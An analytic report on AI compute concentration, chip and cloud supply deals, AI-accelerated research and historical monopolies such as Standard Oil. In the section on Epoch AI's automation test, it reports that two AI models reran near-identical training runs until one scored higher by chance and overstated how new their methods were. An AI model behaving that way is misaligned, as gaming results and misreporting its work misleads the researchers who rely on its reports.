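No small group of companies controls the electricity supply in the same way. Developers deal with many utilities and local authorities, and some plan to generate their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers, over 90 times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, though many of these plants may never open. New sites need permits and grid connections, and 龙 notes that local governments sometimes oppose them. The resulting delays make a data center that already has power very valuable, whoever owns it.

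Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

### How much compute is left to buy

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, the equivalent of only about 16 million H100s was running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running total and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

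In September, Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI. Dividing its middle estimates by the two possible totals gives the following shares.

| World's operating compute, end of 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million H100-equivalents | 11% | 18% | 38% |
| 12 million H100-equivalents | 15% | 24% | 51% |

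The newer estimates agree with the older ones, except that the five developers' share reaches about half of the total if installation is slow. Neither set includes the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as 5 percentage points. Most of the remaining compute probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos for Google's and Meta's users.

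The largest developers can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking over compute that others now use. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years, and after five years it is 20% × (4/3)^5, or 84%. The table compares this case with two others.

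| The two developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 84% |
| 4x | 2.6x | 20% | 31% | 47% | 73% | Over 100% (impossible) |
| 3x | 2.6x | 20% | 23% | 27% | 31% | 41% |

Epoch AI's more recent one-year figure for growth in world capacity is a factor of 2.6. At that rate, the two developers reach 80% in a little over three years if they still quadruple their compute each year. If they only triple it, as OpenAI has roughly done with its compute spending, they need almost ten. Because the date depends so much on these rates, five years is best taken as an example rather than a forecast.

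Forecasts don't suggest that growth in world chip production is about to speed up. In June, JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to rise 61%, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, and then 43%, to 23.3 million in 2027 (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Total computing power grows faster than these counts because each new generation of chips is more powerful.

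Developers also have to compete for the remaining compute, much of which cloud companies have promised to other customers under long contracts. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused most of the 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026.

Once the largest developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling its compute then, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, Epoch AI calculates. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled that each year, it would spend $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

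Once spare compute ran out, a leader would also find it harder to pull away without its rivals losing compute. Suppose two developers hold 80% of the world's compute, the leader with 44% and the follower with 36%. For the leader to have three times as much as the follower within that 80%, the split would have to become 60% and 20%. The follower's share would fall by almost half, and its suppliers would have to decide whether to let that happen.

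### Whom a supplier would rather serve

Suppose one supplier has 100 chips to sell each year. The leading developer will pay $50,000 for each and would buy all of them, while its only rival can pay $40,000. The supplier earns $5 million if it sells everything to the leader, but only $4.6 million if it sells 60 chips to the leader and 40 to the rival.

Now suppose the rival closes down after a year without chips. The leader is then the only customer, so it can bargain the price down to $30,000, and the supplier earns $3 million in the second year. Over the two years, the supplier earns $8 million by serving the leader alone and $9.2 million by serving both, so it earns more by keeping the rival in business than by selling only to the highest bidder.

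The result is different if 100 suppliers have one chip each. Each earns $10,000 more by selling to the leader, and one chip wouldn't have saved the rival. So they all sell to the leader, and a year later they face a single powerful customer. A dominant chip supplier may therefore protect followers better than a competitive market would, although competition between suppliers also tends to increase production and lower prices for everyone.

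A supplier that builds its own models earns money when it rents a chip to a competitor, but its own researchers can't use that chip, and the competitor may use it to win the supplier's customers. Renting still makes sense if the supplier would earn less by keeping the chip.

### How chip and cloud companies have divided supply

Nvidia has behaved much like the single large supplier. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely watches how the company divides its chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026) adds that he wants those customers to stay loyal to Nvidia rather than turn to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. If loyalty affects who gets chips, a developer can't always get them sooner by earning more.

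Nvidia also invests in smaller cloud companies and AI firms. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* explains this as an attempt to develop new customers, because a few large ones account for a growing share of its sales and some may cut back. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang increased such financing when even major cloud companies found Nvidia's chips too expensive and a large supply of silicon and memory was about to arrive. Some commentators took this as a sign that Nvidia had created the shortage deliberately, but that is speculation. Nvidia must order parts long before it receives them, which could also explain why it had too little supply at one time and too much at another.

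Cloud companies have also spread their sales widely. The table shows which large developers each company has agreed to supply, based on accounts from Epoch AI and 龙.

| Owner of the compute | Its own AI developer | Other developers it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| SpaceX | xAI | Anthropic, Google |
| Amazon | A less advanced effort | Anthropic, OpenAI |
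| Microsoft | A less advanced effort | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Oracle | None | OpenAI, Meta |
| CoreWeave | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |

Every company in the table supplies at least two large developers besides its own. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer for years, yet in November 2025 it agreed to rent about a gigawatt of computing capacity to Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and in February 2026 it signed up OpenAI as a customer.

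Google gave up the most by using chips outside its own AI lab. It had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, more than twice what OpenAI used. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents to outside customers and also runs Google's own models for companies. Much of the rest supports products such as advertising. That left Google DeepMind with about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as OpenAI used, although Google could have given it a clear lead. Google plans to give the cloud business slightly more than half of its AI compute in 2026.

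Google also sells TPUs to Anthropic, one of DeepMind's strongest competitors. Under an agreement from April 2026, Anthropic is to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom between 2027 and 2031, according to the investor site inter.capital. Google profits from these sales and from its shares in Anthropic, and the extra sales spread the cost of developing each chip over more units. Google apparently judged that these benefits outweigh the help it gives a rival.

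Spreading sales this way makes it hard for either OpenAI or Anthropic to shut out the other. It doesn't help smaller developers nearly as much, since cloud companies can keep two or three strong customers and still leave everyone else short of compute. Anthropic depends heavily on a few suppliers. Amazon and Google account for 11 of the at least 14.8 gigawatts it secured in the eleven months before September 2026.

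### Why xAI rented its data center to Anthropic

Anthropic could not serve all its customers in the spring of 2026. It counted usage during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' allowances, as Alderson (2026) describes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. Axios reported in April that OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI was securing the best compute and that Anthropic might have to settle for worse.

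In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had used for its Grok models. Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, which was close to half of all the compute xAI used at the end of 2025 and about a quarter of what Anthropic used then.

Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic was an unusual choice for a company trying to catch up, but xAI had several reasons. It had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to Bloomberg (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). It was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus II, according to the prospectus of its parent company, SpaceX (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and Alderson suspects it wanted to show investors the rental income. He thinks the compute shortage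 and xAI's skill at building data centers quickly were real reasons as well.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at the two sites, or about $5.30 per chip per hour, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The deal moved compute from xAI, which had weak sales, to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, as the highest-bidder argument predicts. It also narrowed OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic and left xAI further behind both.

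The two companies have since expanded the agreement. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December 2026. Over three months that would be about $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter.

Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their compute agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. Under the October terms, notice can begin only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so the two main agreements could end by early April and the end of May. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that much of Anthropic's long-term capacity is due to arrive after that. SpaceX, a competitor, could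 therefore take away a large part of Anthropic's compute at short notice, however much Anthropic was earning.

Anthropic may end its rental from SpaceX before SpaceX does. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting in the second half of 2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but suggested that the opposite might happen (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026). Later that month, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rate (钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*).

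SpaceX also cut its rents for small groups of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, from $15 or $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the lower price. If a small customer pays $15 and a large one pays $11, the large one gets 36% more compute from the same budget. Big buyers usually get a discount, but this one nearly disappeared when supply improved, so most of it probably came from the shortage. This is good evidence that scarcity can give the largest developers cheaper compute, which is one of the advantages that let a leader grow faster than its rivals.

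### Contracts that keep others out

If the world will have 100 units of compute next year and customers have already reserved 70, a follower that wants 10 more has to win a third of what remains. It will probably also pay more than customers who reserved earlier. By Parekh's figures, rents for Nvidia's B200 chips were 48% higher in late November than in late August, even after falling from their peak. A developer that had fixed its rent in August would be paying about a third less than a new customer.

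Anthropic has gained from committing early to buy compute. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), compute took a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 than a year before, which the company attributes in its prospectus to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already agreed to buy.

Many of these contracts are hard to get out of. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums for the capacity they deliver, even if it goes unused, according to Second Order by TKN's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Such terms can keep compute from rivals even when Anthropic has no use for it, but they also give Anthropic a strong reason to rent out what it doesn't need. Brokers say some AI startups are already quietly subletting servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers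 Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

Growth in supply makes contracts for existing chips less important. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, today's capacity will make up 38% of the total in one year and 15% in two. A developer that reserved every chip in the world today would still leave most of 2028's compute open to others. To keep rivals out for longer, it would have to reserve future production. Many of Anthropic's agreements for future capacity still depend on suppliers securing money, sites or permits.

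The warning that OpenAI was locking up supply fits this pattern. OpenAI may well have taken much of the best capacity available in April, but a month later Anthropic found 300,000 H100-equivalents that another developer was willing to give up, though only on a short contract at a high price. OpenAI's early buying made catching up more expensive for Anthropic but did not prevent it.

### Designing chips instead of buying them

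A developer that designs its own chips can avoid paying a chip designer's profit. Suppose Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make, and a developer can design an equally good one for $2 billion. The developer saves $30,000 on each chip and recovers the design cost after about 67,000 chips. It saves $28 billion overall if it needs a million chips, but loses money if it needs only 50,000. Custom chips therefore favor the largest developers, if their designs work as well as Nvidia's.

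Google has gone furthest in developing its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs provide almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon has its Trainium chips, and OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño. Anthropic has reportedly explored making a chip with Samsung.

Designing a custom chip doesn't increase the supply of memory or packaging. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own has to compete for memory with Nvidia, which is a bigger and longer-standing customer of the memory makers. During a memory shortage, a custom chip may mainly let the developer pay less for the same limited number of chips.

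Developers can also put pressure on Nvidia without designing their own chips. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and in July it ordered two gigawatts of chips from AMD. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, sees this as a threat to Nvidia's ability to set prices. Smaller developers can try the same approach if Google and Amazon will supply them, but they need engineers who can make their software run well on each kind of chip.

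### What to watch in 2027

By late November 2026 the shortage seemed to be easing, at least for finished Nvidia chips. Sellers had unsold servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, and rents for Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 24% since mid-October. Parekh expects new US limits on Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia to free up more chips for American customers. A few weeks of falling rents don't show that the shortage is over, particularly while memory remains scarce. But if chips become plentiful, suppliers will have much less power to choose between developers, and access to money will matter more.

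SpaceX's decision about Anthropic's contracts could be an early test of whether suppliers will limit a leading developer for competitive reasons. SpaceX would be doing so if it took the capacity back for Grok while Anthropic was still offering the market price. If Anthropic left because it had found cheaper chips elsewhere, that would show only that the market had improved. Google faces a similar choice every year when it divides its compute between DeepMind and its cloud customers.

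Comparing developers' shares of spending and deliveries would reveal more about suppliers' influence than any single contract. Suppose two developers order the same kind of chip at the same time, and the leader accounts for 60% of their combined spending. If it receives 70% of the chips, suppliers are adding to its lead through lower prices or better access. If it receives only 50%, they are limiting its lead. Developers rarely publish enough to make this comparison, but rental prices for large and small customers offer a rough substitute. If the gap between those prices widened again in the next shortage, followers would be paying more to keep up.

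## Whether AI research done by AI enlarges the leader's advantage

A developer that can't get more chips can still train a more capable model on the ones it has by improving its training methods, data and code. AI now helps researchers find these improvements, so each good model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. This research loop runs alongside the reinvestment loop, but it doesn't depend on customers, and its gains don't have to wait for new chips to be made.

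### Better methods on the same chips

If two developers spend the same amount and each start with 100 units of chips, doubling every year, both will own 800 units after three years. If the leader's research makes each chip three times as productive every year and the follower's makes each chip 2.5 times as productive, the leader's chips will then do the work of 21,600 of the original units and the follower's the work of 12,500. The leader's chips will therefore do 1.73 times as much work as the follower's, despite equal spending.

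A new chip adds only its own computing power, whereas a new method makes every chip its owner has more productive. But a rival that learns the method can use it too. If the follower in the example copied each of the leader's improvements four months late, the lead would stay at 1.44 times. The research loop can therefore widen a lead faster than buying chips can, but leaks erode a lead from research more than one from chips.

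In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better methods. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in two or three days.

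Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that show which methods work, and a developer with more chips can test more ideas. Income from customers still matters when AI does the research, because it pays for the experiments.

### Chips for customers or for experiments

A chip can't serve customers and run an experiment at the same time. Epoch AI's spending figures for three developers show that each spent a larger share on research in 2025 than OpenAI's half.

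| Developer | Period | Serving customers | Research | Research share | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% | $0.91 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 79% | $2.68 |
| Zhipu | January to June 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 95% | $6.78 |

The smaller developers put a larger share into research mainly because they had few customers to serve, and investors paid for most of it. Nobody has published comparable figures for late 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose the split regularly. Their sample disclosure uses illustrative figures, with 64% of compute going to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

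The best split of compute between research and serving customers depends on how fast research is moving. In the example below, a developer has 100 units of compute. Each unit that serves customers earns enough to pay for 2.5 units next year, ignoring staff and other costs. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so 50% more compute speeds up research by only about 22%.

| | 60 units serve, 40 do research | 40 units serve, 60 do research |
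|---|---|---|
| Units the developer can pay for next year | 150 | 100 |
| Slow research: gain per chip | 3x | 3.8x |
| Slow research: effective compute | 450 | 384 |
| Fast research: gain per chip | 10x | 16.8x |
| Fast research: effective compute | 1,500 | 1,680 |

When methods improve threefold a year, the developer does better by serving customers and buying chips. At tenfold, it does better by moving chips to research, even though it ends up with a third fewer chips. The two choices are equal at about sixfold. A chip shortage also favors research, since extra income is less useful when there is little compute to buy.

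If AI keeps speeding up research, developers will have more reason to turn customers away and will need investors to replace the lost income. A leader that depends on sales could then fall behind a rival whose investors let it put nearly all its resources into research.

### Keeping the best model inside the company

A developer can also stop selling its best model. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24), Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer think the companies can release these models safely. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some say the companies should stop training new ones.

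OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

The debate over whether to withhold or sell a model is about safety, but the choice would also affect the developer's lead. A developer can sell a model and use it for its own research at the same time. Withholding the model frees chips that would otherwise serve customers, and protects the developer from rivals that would distill the model or use it as a research assistant. The better a model is at AI research, the more a developer helps its rivals by selling it.

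Withholding a model reduces the developer's revenue by an amount that depends on what competitors do. If OpenAI withheld its best model and Anthropic sold an equally good one, customers and developers that rely on distillation would both turn to Anthropic's. If both companies withheld their best models, neither would lose customers to the other, and developers that rely on distillation would have only older models to copy. Withholding would then increase both companies' lead over everyone else, but not necessarily either one's lead over the other.

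### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the research loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

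The table combines numbers from two summaries of the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The index in the table is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |
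| Scores on the index, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same scores, other ways of analyzing them | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | about 12x |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause.

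Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. People who see only public releases would therefore notice the acceleration late.

Staff gave the 12x figure in informal polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the figure could be compatible with a company moving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

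Some ordinary progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up. If better methods account for two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labor and research compute grows no faster than before, labor has to become about 6 times as effective (2.5²). Further improvements also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about 10 times.

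By the same calculation, a better model gives the leader only a limited advantage. If AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as effective and the follower's five times, and both have the same compute for experiments, the leader's research is only 1.4 times as fast as the follower's (the square root of 2). Doubling the leader's compute for experiments would help it just as much.

Anthropic's programmers also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculates that coding tools alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

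Outsiders can't check METR's overall judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but couldn't publish its reasons. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

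### What AI can't yet do alone

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. A test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), suggests the same. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

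GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for time reduces the figure to 15%. It also seems to have borrowed from older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved a gain of only 2%, according to the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

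Newer models that already knew the paper did better but still fell short of its result. They had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

These results cover a single task, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 was its developer's best model by the time they appeared. They don't contradict METR's finding, because a model can save a researcher days of programming without being able to run a project. But they do suggest that AI research still needs people, in which case the leader's advantage depends partly on researchers whom a rival can hire. If AI could do the whole job, more of the advantage would come from models that the leader can keep to itself.

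### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked which effect would be stronger if AI did all the research with a fixed stock of chips.

The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

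| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* could plausibly be above 1. If it is, a lead over a rival with the same chips would tend to grow unless copying outweighed this effect, as with the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated.

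A shortage of compute for experiments makes acceleration harder. If experiments and labor matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the AI's labor multiplies research effort by only 1.4, and *r* must be above 2 for progress to speed up. The threshold would be lower if better methods also reduced the compute that experiments need.

Many methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Some apparent research progress then comes from larger training runs, and a developer with a fixed number of chips would lose that part. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and he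 wants them to publish data that would show how large it is.

Such methods favor large developers, because a small follower gains little by copying them. They give Anthropic and OpenAI much less advantage over each other, because both train at large scale.

Some forecasters now expect the loop to speed up soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. They predict that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is possible, but the prediction relies heavily on one year of acceleration at one company, and METR's range for that year is wide.

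### One developer's speed-up or everyone's

If AI doubles the pace of research at every frontier developer, and copying speeds up as much, the leader is no further ahead than before. METR studied only Anthropic. Its two main figures are 1.9x for Anthropic and 1.4x with all developers included. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers other explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

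The models on sale suggest that the speed-up is at least partly shared. Anthropic made about two years of progress at its old pace between October 2025 and October 2026. If OpenAI had started level with Anthropic and made only one year of progress, it would now be far behind, but the two companies' best public models shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. Either OpenAI sped up too, or Anthropic had been behind and used its extra speed to catch up, or Anthropic's lead is in models it hasn't released. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which gives some support to the idea that it was catching up.

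OpenAI's researchers seem to have AI help as good as Anthropic's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The test did not cover the stronger models that both companies use internally.

An earlier acceleration spread through the whole industry. Epoch AI found that the best score by any developer on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also credited it to reasoning models, which spread from OpenAI to its rivals within months. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the doubling it found at Anthropic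 is in addition to most of that earlier gain.

AI research assistance may be harder to copy than the idea of a reasoning model. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently believes it knows something its rivals don't. This is weak evidence of a lead, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind surely have secrets too.

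The best way to settle the question would be to repeat METR's assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using the same tests and dating each model from the day most employees could use it. If two developers were level today and one improved at 2 times the old pace while the other improved at 1.5 times, after a year the first would be ahead by six months of progress at the old pace. This comparison would require good tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

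Some comparable data already exist. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how the company's pretraining loss had changed since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan answered with Anthropic's figures. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. If one company's loss began to fall much faster than the other's, that would suggest a private advantage in methods. But the comparison would not show any advantage in reinforcement learning, and a company could also lower its loss by using more compute.

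Regular disclosures of how much compute each developer uses for research would help separate these causes. If a developer improved faster than its rivals with the same amount of research compute, and kept doing so after they'd had several months to copy its methods, it would have the kind of advantage that widens a lead.

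## Past companies that reinvested their way to dominance

AI companies are too young to show how long a lead built from earnings can last. Several older companies reinvested their profits until they dominated an industry, and most of them later lost ground.

| Company | What it invested in | Share near its peak | What weakened its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Refineries, pipelines, storage | 90–95% of US refining capacity (about 1880) | New oil fields and products, then a court-ordered break-up |
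| Ford | Assembly-line factories | About 60% of US cars and trucks (1921) | Buyers wanted more comfortable cars |
| IBM | A family of compatible computers | About 70% of large computers (1960s and 1970s) | Smaller, cheaper computers |
| Intel | Chip design and factories | Over 80% of PC processors | Smartphones and manufacturing delays |
| TSMC | Factories that make other firms' chips | About two thirds of contract chip making (2024) | Still leads |
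| Amazon | Warehouses and data centers | About 40% of US online retail | Still leads |

All six companies are famous successes, so they are a poor guide to a typical leader's chances. They are more useful for studying how reinvestment builds a lead and what weakens it.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil made most of its money from kerosene for lamps. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) puts its share of US refining capacity at 90% to 95% in 1880, 82% in 1899 and 70% in 1906. By 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up, the share was down to 64%, so rivals had already taken about a third of the market.

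According to aukevisser.nl, a website on the history of oil tankers, the company earned about $839 million between 1882 and 1906, paid two thirds of this to shareholders and spent the remaining $290 million on expansion.

Large refineries and pipelines lowered Standard's costs, but it also had help from the railroads. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, found that Standard policed a cartel among the railroads that carried oil, shifting its own shipments between them to keep each at its agreed share of the traffic. In return, the railroads helped Standard buy other refineries and kept new refiners out. Ida Tarbell, the journalist who exposed many of the company's methods, thought such privileges were decisive but did not fully explain its success. In the chapter *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company* (reprinted by Observatory), she also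 credited its attention to small expenses and its willingness to make big investments.

Standard Oil's greater size gave it little further cost advantage over competitors big enough to run efficient plants. *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011) cites a 1907 government study that found Standard's refineries had nearly the same unit costs as those of the larger of its rivals.

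Standard Oil kept growing while it lost market share, because US production of refined oil rose 8.5-fold between about 1880 and 1909. If output matched capacity, Standard's production rose about sixfold and its rivals' combined production more than thirtyfold. Standard's lead over its combined rivals more than tripled in barrels, but the ratio of its production to theirs fell from about 12 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

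Williamson and colleagues give three reasons why rivals could enter: new oil fields, new products and Standard Oil's slow or mistaken responses. Between 1876 and 1882, crude output roughly tripled, mainly at the Bradford field in Pennsylvania, and Standard couldn't build pipelines and tanks fast enough to control it all. After 1900, Standard bought only about 10% of the oil from the new Gulf Coast fields. Texas had taken legal action against Standard's main affiliate there, and the local oil yielded little kerosene.

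But that oil burned well as fuel, and newcomers such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company built businesses on it. Standard's share of fuel oil sales fell from about 85% in 1899 to 31% a decade later. It still sold about 75% of the country's kerosene, but kerosene's share of the value of the main refined products fell from 86% in 1879 to 27% in 1914.

Oil refining was also cheap to enter. A refinery that could process 7,500 barrels of Oklahoma and Kansas oil a day cost about $550,000 in 1906. The average industrial company in a sample from that year had $1.5 million of capital, so an ordinary group of investors could afford to compete.

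Standard nearly missed the next big product as well. Around 1909 William Burton, who worked for its Indiana subsidiary, developed thermal cracking, which gets much more gasoline from each barrel of oil. The subsidiary asked headquarters for $1 million, about 3% of the group's average yearly profit, to install the process. Headquarters refused because it seemed too risky. The Indiana company went ahead only after the break-up, and by 1920 refiners had used Burton's process to make 91 million barrels of gasoline.

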